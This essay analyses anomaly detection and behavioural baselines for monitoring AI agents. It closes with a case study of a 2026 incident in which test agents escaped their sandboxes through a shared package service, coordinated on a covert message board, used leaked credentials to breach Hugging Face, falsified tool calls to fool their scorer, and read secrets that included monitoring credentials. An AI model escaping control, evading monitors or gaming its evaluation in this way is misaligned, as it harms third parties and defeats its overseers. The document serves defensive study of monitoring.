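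A detector's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Siva Kumar (2015), in *Suppressing false alerts in data security*, describes a familiar situation in which a company buys a detection system and false alerts then inundate its engineers. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same careful analysis as real detections.

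Acting on every alert takes a lot of resources, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A simple policy would be to act only after a second alert about the same session. In the example above, the odds that a session is harmful start at about 1 to 10,000, and each alert multiplies them by 90% / 1%, or 90. One alert raises the probability of harm to 0.9%, and a second, independent alert raises it to about 45%.

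Two alerts about the same session are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused one test to flag a harmless session may well affect the other. Waiting for a second alert also gives a harmful agent more time.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If a wave of prompt injections made 1,000 of the day's sessions harmful, nearly half the alerts would be correct even with a false-positive rate of 1%. Axelsson also pointed out that someone using a stolen account may generate many unusual events, which gives an anomaly detector several chances to detect the intrusion.

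### Harms that nobody listed

Anomaly detection needs no list of possible harms, unlike signature detection, which searches for known attack patterns. Axelsson discusses tests of signature detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. He also says anomaly detection could find abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy. An example would be an agent that is allowed to read any contract and reads all of them in one evening.

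An anomaly detector can also reveal a path that the system's designers missed. Suppose the analyst who calculated the accounts assistant's worst case didn't know about the nightly job that runs scripts from the shared folder. For three months, the assistant saves only spreadsheets and summaries in the folder, and then it saves a script. No rule forbids this, but a detector that records file types would give it a high score.

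Someone who investigates before 2 a.m. can remove the script, find the nightly job and correct the calculation. Even if the script were harmless, the alert would be useful, although researchers measuring the detector's accuracy would count the alert as a false positive.

This works only if the designers chose file type as a feature. If the detector counts files without recording their types, the script looks like another summary. The designers have to measure something that the harm would change, though they don't have to predict the harm.

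### Why companies rarely deployed learned detectors

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, noted that researchers had published many studies of machine learning for detecting network intrusions, often with good results, yet companies rarely used such detectors in practice. They gave several reasons:

- Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them.
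- Mistakes are unusually expensive. A bad product recommendation costs a shop very little, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Normal network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common.
- An alert shows that something is unusual, and the analyst still has to work out what it means.
- Researchers had little realistic data for testing their detectors.

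Axelsson had raised a similar concern, suspecting that the attacks in the DARPA test data changed between training and testing while the harmless background traffic did not. If so, the tests would have favoured detectors that classed only a very narrow range of behaviour as normal. Those detectors might raise many more false alarms in a real company, where people often do new but harmless things.

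Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful. They advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to understand why a detector works before trusting its results. For the accounts assistant, a detector for unusual payments would probably be easier to interpret than one that scores everything the assistant does.

In 2026, Sharif described the monitoring of staff accounts with UEBA as mature. Companies evidently find it worth buying, but that doesn't show that its false-positive rate is low, and agents may behave less regularly than staff.

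## Why baselines of normal behaviour fit non-human actors poorly

Denning's model and UEBA both grew out of monitoring people at work. Agents aren't people, so their past behaviour may be a poor guide to what they will do next. Whether this is a real problem depends on what a baseline needs from the actor it describes:

- One stable actor uses each identity, such as a login.
- The actor's future tasks resemble its past ones.
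- Its legitimate behaviour changes more slowly than the detector can learn.
- Harmful acts are unusual, and unusual acts are mostly harmful.

Here is roughly how far these hold for an accountant, a program that delivers email, and a general-purpose agent that does whatever staff ask:

| What a baseline needs | Accountant | Mail program | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable actor per identity | Usually, unless someone shares or steals the login | Yes | Often not, because its model, instructions and users can all change |
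| Future tasks like past ones | Mostly | Almost always | Not reliably |
| Change slower than learning | Usually | Yes, except when the company installs a new version | No, because a new model can change its behaviour overnight |
| Harmful acts unusual, unusual acts harmful | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes, but new and harmless acts are common |

The accounts assistant falls between the mail program and the general-purpose agent. It has one job, but a language model still chooses each step.

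### Fixed programs can be very regular

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by which of its system calls occur close together. System calls are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file. Suppose a program always reads or writes a file after opening it. If an attacker makes it open a file and then start another program, that sequence is new, and a detector can flag it.

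In their first experiments, this definition of normal stayed stable for standard Unix programs and detected several common intrusions through sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends files to a printer. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour both by exercising as many ordinary uses of a program as they could and by recording programs in live use. Short sequences of calls again separated normal from abnormal behaviour well.

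These experiments covered only a few programs, but they show that being non-human isn't the main problem. Sendmail's behaviour is regular because its code allows only certain calls to follow one another. A language model chooses its next action after reading text, so new text can lead to a sequence of actions it has never produced before.

Ordinary software can be open-ended too. A Unix shell is a fixed program, but what it does depends on the commands people type. A baseline for everything done through a shell would therefore have much the same problems as one for a general-purpose agent.

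### Several actors behind one login

An accountant's login normally belongs to one person, who sleeps at night and can be in only one place. A detector can therefore flag a login from London followed by one from Singapore an hour later. An agent's normal operation can involve fifty copies running in several data centres at three in the morning.

The login is also weak evidence of who is acting. If the finance and legal teams use the same general-purpose agent through one account, the account's baseline mixes two jobs and describes neither well. The company can reduce this problem by giving each team's agent a separate login and recording the model version and standing instructions with every event.

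Prompt injection is harder to detect than a stolen password. Someone who steals an accountant's password behaves differently from the accountant, and a detector can look for the difference. An injected instruction changes the model's goal but leaves the model, its tools and its habits the same.

### New tasks

New tasks can overwhelm a detector that works well on familiar ones. Let *n* be the share of harmless sessions that involve a new kind of task. Then:

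False-positive rate = (1 − *n*) × (rate on familiar tasks) + *n* × (rate on new tasks)

Suppose the detector never flags familiar harmless tasks but flags half of new harmless tasks. If 5% of harmless sessions bring a new kind of task, its false-positive rate is 2.5%. A company with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 2,500 false alerts a day. In the earlier example, for half of the alerts to be true, no more than nine a day could be false. The company would stay within that limit only if no more than 18 harmless sessions a day brought a new kind of task.

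A general-purpose agent is useful largely because people can keep giving it new kinds of tasks. An accountant gets new kinds of tasks occasionally, and the mail program sendmail gets essentially none.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much a detector can depend on having seen a task before. The main data came from RAS-Eval, a collection of agent sessions on 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The data consisted of 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both.

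Zavrak trained classifiers to separate the two groups. Some used only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were. Others used the content of the calls and responses, converted into numbers that represent their meaning.

The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A random split can put sessions on the same task in both the training and test data, which a task-disjoint test prevents.

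| What the classifier uses | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata classifier seems to work well until it is tested on new tasks. Zavrak attributes this to different tasks using different tools, which lets the classifier memorise tasks instead of learning to recognise attacks. For example, if nearly all the training sessions that set alarms were attacked, it could do well by treating every alarm as suspicious. The 0.640 is an average over three runs that varied a lot (standard deviation 0.106), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

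This is only indirect evidence about baselines, because Zavrak's classifiers learned from labelled attacks while a baseline learns from normal behaviour. Zavrak also pretrained a classifier on benign sessions, which didn't help. With 10% of the labels, its AUROC was 0.686, compared with 0.800 without pretraining. The benign sessions therefore seem to have been of little use by themselves, though this didn't test an anomaly detector either.

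The data also have a confound. Eight language models produced the benign sessions, but all the attacked sessions came from one of them, glm-4-flash, so a classifier might score well by recognising that model's style. Zavrak tried to identify glm-4-flash's benign sessions from metadata and got an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, so the confound probably doesn't explain the metadata results. It could still have inflated the content results, but there were too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to test this.

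Even if we accept the content results, analysts would have many false alerts to review. The classifier with the highest AUROC on new tasks, 0.975, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of benign ones. At 100,000 benign sessions a day, it would raise about 7,100 false alerts. Another classifier caught only 37% of 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed just what the agent sent to a tool. Replacing the account number in a payment would be an attack of this kind.

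### How far agents repeat themselves

A baseline also works better if an agent does the same task in much the same way each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 short tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model tried each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces (records of what the agent did). The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the model.

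Yagubyan compared pairs of runs in two ways:

- Tool sequence similarity starts from the number of tool names you would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's. It divides this by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1.
- Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in both runs. It divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values in the two calls together.

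Suppose the accounts assistant handles the same invoice twice. The first time, it calls the email, ledger and payment tools. The second time, it checks the ledger twice before paying. The sequences differ by one added call and the longer one has four calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If the two payments have the same amount and account but different reference text, they share two of four distinct values, so their argument consistency is 0.5.

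Across all models and tasks, the averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. For deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", they fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

Baselines may have some use when a detector knows which task an agent is doing, because it can then learn which tools the agent normally calls and in what order. An unusual order may be a useful warning. When a model's tool sequences for a task were very similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar.

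The results for arguments are less encouraging, because a call's arguments often determine whether it does harm. Yagubyan found no significant link between varying arguments and failure, and concluded that the variation was benign. That seems fair for a test without an attacker. But in the invoice example, changing the account number would give the same consistency score, 0.5, as changing the reference text. A detector has to treat the account number as a separate feature so that harmless variation doesn't hide harmful changes.

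All six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) are now old. Their average sequence similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini, so current models could easily differ too. Even the hard tasks needed only about three calls on average, and small differences have more time to build up in longer tasks.

Developers can't remove the variation just by making a model always choose its most probable output. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that tools may return different results and that differences in hardware and rounding can affect the model. They had more success by rewarding models for consistency during training. The agents' progress varied less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, with reductions of up to 50.5%, and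 the agents got further with their tasks in all eight. Developers therefore seem to have some control over how regularly an agent behaves.

### When the model changes

An accountant's habits usually change slowly. A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which changes every copy at once.

Behaviour can change greatly between versions of a model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how different versions of a model review the same research papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions moved a single version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The models were giving opinions about papers rather than making tool calls, but an agent that approves invoices would turn similar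 judgements into payments.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of model behaviour over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, so randomness probably doesn't account for all of the change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

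A company can rebuild its baseline after an update it knows about, but providers may also change models without announcing it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case from an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated an agent that adapts itself. A measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, which used the same protocol and the same dated model name. The researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation, though eight exact zeros might also come from a fault they missed.

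The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is weaker. In a small manual check, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. This single failure could be ordinary variation. In the same check, tasks with structured data changed more between Claude versions than database and login functions did.

None of these works measured how an update affects an anomaly detector's false-positive rate, which is what a company would most want to know.

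*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new version, the company should suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, build a new one through a validation test and only then restart the agent. Keeping the old baseline may cause false alarms or mislead people into thinking the monitor still works. The method is untested and doesn't help with unannounced updates.

AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. If the provider updates the model every eight weeks and the company rebuilds the baseline from live data each time, the agent will be without a finished baseline for between a quarter and a half of the time.

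A company can collect a baseline for a new model in hours, which it cannot do for a newly hired accountant. It can give the model recorded tasks from last month, using simulated tools so that no money moves. Hofmeyr and colleagues did something similar when they deliberately exercised Unix programs. However, the baseline covers only the kinds of task that were recorded.

Comparing an agent with its peers, as Sharif recommends, can help explain a sudden change. If every agent's behaviour shifts on the same day, an update is a more likely cause than an attack on one of them. But if an update gives every copy the same harmful behaviour, none will stand out from the group.

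### Unusual acts and harmful acts

Whether an act is harmful often depends on whether someone authorised it, and the act itself may not show this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines the related problem of finding agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval, whether or not the agents misbehave.

They call two programs behavioural twins if the programs behave identically but differ in identity, for example because they contact different services. One of their test agents repeatedly contacted Anthropic's model service and sent commands to a shell. Its twin ran the same script but contacted a public index of Python software.

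An agent and its twin have the same observable behaviour, leaving aside names and addresses. A detector that uses only this behaviour must give both programs the same result, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

Canale and Soulis tested this by running 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were twins, five times each. Two simple rules looked for a program that had a secure web connection and had started a shell. One caught nine of the agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and `npm install`, a routine command for installing software.

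Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service a program contacts. It caught each of the 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. This result overstates its accuracy, because they had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. They also accept that a better behavioural detector might tell twins like theirs apart by finer details, such as the timing of a model's responses.

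The argument also applies to misbehaving agents, although the work behind it didn't test any. A payment that a manager asked for can look exactly like one prompted by an injected email, so a detector needs information about where the request came from, such as FIDES's labels.

Unusual behaviour is easier to interpret in a fixed program, since there are few innocent reasons for sendmail to make a sequence of system calls it has never made before. If an accountant does something unusual, an analyst can ask why. An agent can answer questions too, but if an email has misled it, its explanation may just repeat the email's claims.

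Zavrak's review of earlier work mentions a detector with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, but this figure is questionable evidence against baselines. It comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), where a model misclassified 10 of 15 harmless workflows. One of these workflows queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified it as data theft.

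That model was trained on 80,851 examples, most of them involving attacks, and its developers think this led it to treat any series of steps as a possible threat. A baseline is learned from normal behaviour, so this was almost the opposite of testing one. The sample was also tiny, with 10 errors in 15 workflows, so the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 38% to 88%.

### Comparing an agent with the same task

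Many of these problems look less serious if the detector compares an agent with earlier runs of the same task, instead of with everything it has done before. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector of this kind for agents that follow a set workflow. It works in four steps:

1. It uses normal runs to work out which tools come before others and which can run in either order.
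2. It splits each run into short units. If a patient tells a clinic's agent about ankle pain and anxiety, one unit leads to orthopaedics and another to psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. For each new run, the detector checks whether it has seen every unit before and whether the rules' conditions hold.

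The test used the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used a new sequence of tools. The rest used a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as sending someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent with the model DeepSeek-V3. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalies the detector catches. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 0.814 and 0.739.

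We can work out from the precision, recall and accuracy that Liu, Ruan and colleagues report that about half the test runs were abnormal and about 3% of the normal clinic runs caused an alert. Even at that rate, most alerts would be false in a company where harmful runs are rare.

TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. It caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the workflow. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. The paper gives no false-positive rate alongside this result.

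TraceAegis depends heavily on the workflow having a clear structure. Removing the part that splits runs into units lowered its F1 score on the clinic agent from 0.948 to 0.499 with one model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another. It also needs a set of clean, normal runs for each kind of job. New runs can add relationships between tools but can't remove any, so if an attack gets into the training data, TraceAegis may keep accepting that sequence of tools.

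In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to read an agent's task and steps, decide whether anything went wrong, and identify the first bad step. Their data contained 63,484 runs on 13 tasks, and half of the runs were normal. They made the other half by inserting an error into a normal run and having a language model continue from there, so they knew where each error began without labelling it by hand.

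The errors were failed tasks, wasted steps and cases where the agent should have stopped but carried on. None of these categories was designed to represent an attack, so the results don't show how well TrajAD would detect one.

TrajAD had an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the extra training, and identified the bad step in 53.8% of cases. The test runs were new, but they came from the same 13 tasks as the training runs.

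Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without any tasks from embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a version trained on them. But its success rate at finding the bad step was only 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for the other version.

TrajAD kept most of its accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of task, which is encouraging. However, the same procedure created the errors in every domain, so the detector may have learned to recognise that procedure's errors. TrajAD is also closer to a model reviewer than to a baseline of normal behaviour, because it learns from labelled mistakes and judges whether the steps make sense for the task.

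Neither approach fully solves the problem of new tasks. TraceAegis has no earlier runs to compare with a general-purpose agent's new task, so the company has to decide whether to flag the task or let it through. TrajAD can still classify the run, but the company has to trust that its training applies to the new task.

### When a baseline becomes a specification

A detector might learn from logs that the vulnerability agent always verifies its findings before writing a report. An engineer could have written the same rule before the agent ran. If the two rules are identical, calling one a baseline and the other a specification may seem pointless.

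If the agent starts to skip verification every day, a baseline that keeps learning will eventually treat this as normal, whereas a specification will still forbid it. A baseline becomes a specification when someone reviews what it has learned, decides that the agent ought to behave that way, and turns off automatic updates.

The review matters because logs contain many patterns that nobody intended. Suppose that in three months of logs the accounts assistant always checks the ledger before paying, never pays more than £3,200 and never pays on a Sunday. The finance manager would probably adopt the ledger check as a rule. The other two patterns may only reflect the invoices suppliers sent and the days staff asked for payments, and enforcing the £3,200 limit would block a genuine £4,500 invoice.

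Once the manager requires a ledger check before each payment, ordinary software can refuse any payment made without one. This requirement is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so the company can rely on it when calculating a worst-case bound. It can't rely on TraceAegis's content check in the same way, because a language model writes the rules for that check and a worst-case calculation has to assume they are wrong.

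Baselines work best for agents that follow a fixed workflow, which are also the agents that are easiest to write a specification for. Learning from logs can still save a lot of effort. It may reveal steps that nobody documented, and it can spare people from writing out by hand which of hundreds of symptoms should lead to which department.

General-purpose agents repeat themselves too little for a detailed baseline of normal behaviour and have too many legitimate ways of working for a detailed specification. A company may do better to monitor a few things that should change little between tasks, such as how much the agent spends and which outside servers it contacts.

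## Both methods in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had restricted what the agents could reach and was monitoring its research systems for suspicious activity. The restrictions had a gap that a reachability analysis could have found. The monitoring produced several warnings, but nobody stopped the agents in time.

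The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

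The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

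### From the first notes to the breach

The trouble began two months before the breach, during training. These are the main events in OpenAI's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on a shared service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service; around the same time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access |
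| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep (a search for open network connections), but staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The service fails; staff discover that agents have taken it over, and shut it down |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
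| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and announces this the next day |

### Why the agents looked for a way out

Some agents had tasks they couldn't do. On 8 May, one had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package service but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on that service asking whether anyone had a file it needed.

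ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model.

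OpenAI and METR differ slightly on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents could generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, but that they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The check apparently didn't exist, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

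OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the incident to models that used misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A worst-case bound would be the same under either explanation.

### What the agents could reach

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. It could install software from an internal package service, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory. OpenAI ran this service so that agents wouldn't have to contact public software sites themselves. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the service.

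The block on direct access worked at least once. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service.

The result of a reachability analysis for these agents depends heavily on which systems we assume they can compromise:

| Systems assumed compromised | What an agent could reach |
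|---|---|
| None | Its own sandbox, the stored packages, and other agents that use the package service |
| The package service | The public internet, and the packages that other workloads install |
| The package service and the machine it runs on | Other systems connected to that machine, and any credentials they hold |

The analysis would have shown that the agents could communicate even without compromising any system. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the test from one another, but let them all use a service where each could see traces of the others' activity. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this risk in shared mechanisms. According to OpenAI, the agents built their first message board in May with the credential they had been given, without exploiting any flaw. After the July rebuild, they made another with only the permissions needed to install packages.

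If the package service is compromised, the worst case becomes too large to express as a useful number. The service must fetch packages from outside, so an agent that controls it might be able to reach any site on the internet. People often publish passwords by mistake. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The bound would have to include harm to any organisation with a leaked password or a flaw that the agents could find.

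On 19 July, agents also took control of a machine that ran the package service. They moved into connected systems and read 956 stored secrets.

In its report, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach shared services that "may provide transitive paths outside the intended environment". Someone could have reached the same conclusion before the test from a diagram of the connections between systems, without knowing about any particular flaw.

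### Whether OpenAI should have assumed a compromise

The case for assuming that the package service would fail is clearer in hindsight than it was beforehand. The flaws were previously unknown, the product came from an established supplier, and many agents needed to install software to do their work. Assuming that every service was compromised would have been uninformative. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness according to how it understood the threat at the time.

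Assuming that one service is compromised is much more modest. It also seems reasonable for this test, in which the agents' task was to find and exploit software flaws with their usual restrictions switched off. If the test was worth running, OpenAI must have thought they might be good at this. The package service was one of the few pieces of outside software the agents could reach.

The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned, after models escaped from earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The Stack also quotes Jason Keirstead, an executive at an AI security company, who questioned why sandboxed agents had access to a caching service at all.

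The case for assuming a compromised package service grew stronger with each event. After 26 May, agents had already reached the internet through the service. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had gained full control of it.

OpenAI responded by fixing the problems it had found. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed each time. But they found a separate flaw, and the first successful connection came less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online.

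These repairs reduced the number of known ways to take over the service, but they didn't limit what an agent could do if it found another. OpenAI could have limited that by disconnecting the service from the internet and loading a fixed set of packages beforehand. An agent that took over the service would then have had no route from there to Hugging Face, unless it could also compromise something with an internet connection. However, some agents would have lacked software they needed, and agents could still have passed messages.

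Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, made a related criticism in July, before OpenAI published its technical report. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI relied on a static assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks each new capability an agent acquires should lead to a fresh assessment of what the agent can do and whether the task should continue. For a reachability analysis, this would mean repeating the calculation whenever an agent gains a credential or access to another machine.

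### Failing to detect and failing to act

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. This was detection, though apparently by people rather than an alarm. Agents continued to misuse the service for another month.

The alert on 27 June was a clearer failure to act. The monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. Although they understood the problem fairly well, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

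The staff's decision may have seemed sensible, since a port sweep isn't surprising in a hacking test, but OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. The alert showed what the agents were doing, but not whether they were allowed to do it.

OpenAI detected the takeover of the service on 5 July and acted quickly, but did too little. It shut the service down the same day and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response in early July didn't know about the board or how much the communication mattered. Someone who had known this might have been less willing to resume the tests on 7 July.

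Between 8 and 18 July, the main failure was in detection. OpenAI's account mentions no internal alert during the attack. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

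Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This may partly be because hacking stands out much more on a company's production servers than in a hacking test.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read the 956 secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an attacker might have gone on to interfere with the monitoring. The possibility of such interference was one of Saltzer and Schroeder's objections to relying on detection.

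### Whether a baseline would have helped

The incident is weak evidence about learned baselines in particular, because OpenAI doesn't explain how its monitoring tool works. A fixed rule can detect a port sweep without a learned baseline. The alert on 19 July, for "unusual identity-related API call activity", sounds more like anomaly detection. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either detection.

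A detector that learned its baseline from this environment would have treated misuse as normal. METR examined records from the part of the package service that held the main message board. Of the roughly 20 million entries in that part, about 1.2 million belonged to the board, and on a first inspection, less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. The detector might have rated an agent installing a package as more suspicious than one planning an attack.

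Comparing agents with their peers might have worked early on. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the board were a minority. The first few to arrive would presumably have stood out because they created many oddly named folders on a service meant for installing software. But OpenAI could also have set a rule against this. If agents have no reason to create folders on the package service, ordinary software can refuse all such requests, and nobody has to judge how unusual they are.

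### OpenAI's claims about its model reviewers

OpenAI has argued that safeguards it already uses elsewhere, or has introduced since, would have caught the attack. These claims mostly concern model reviewers rather than baselines of normal behaviour.

One such reviewer is the "auto-review" mode in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. It checks any tool call that needs extra permissions before it runs, and can block the call or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran it on recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

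OpenAI's result is more encouraging about noticing an attack than about preventing one, because a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions can still let one through. Suppose a reviewer blocks 95% of dangerous actions, and agents make 100 independent attempts, any one of which would be enough for the attack to succeed. The chance that it blocks all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but these agents shared what they learned, so one success could have helped hundreds of others. For alerting, however, one flag can be enough if somebody responds to it.

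A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted to the reviewer. The agents were unusually persistent, and some tried to disguise their actions from the automated scorer. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained tool calls that agents had successfully falsified, though only in small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors ultimately use.

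OpenAI also said in August that its current monitor of the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave a more detailed account in October. The company had replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

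Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop a test. However, OpenAI's timeline puts agents on the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed any secrets. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted the 30 hours from a later escape, around the night of 9 July. If so, it isn't clear whether the monitors missed the earlier connection, whether OpenAI left it out of the replay, or whether the company doesn't count it as leaving the sandbox.

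OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, and acknowledges that hindsight helped it find such behaviour. Testing a monitor on the attack that prompted its expansion is a bit like testing a classifier on tasks from its training data, which made Zavrak's classifiers look better than they were.

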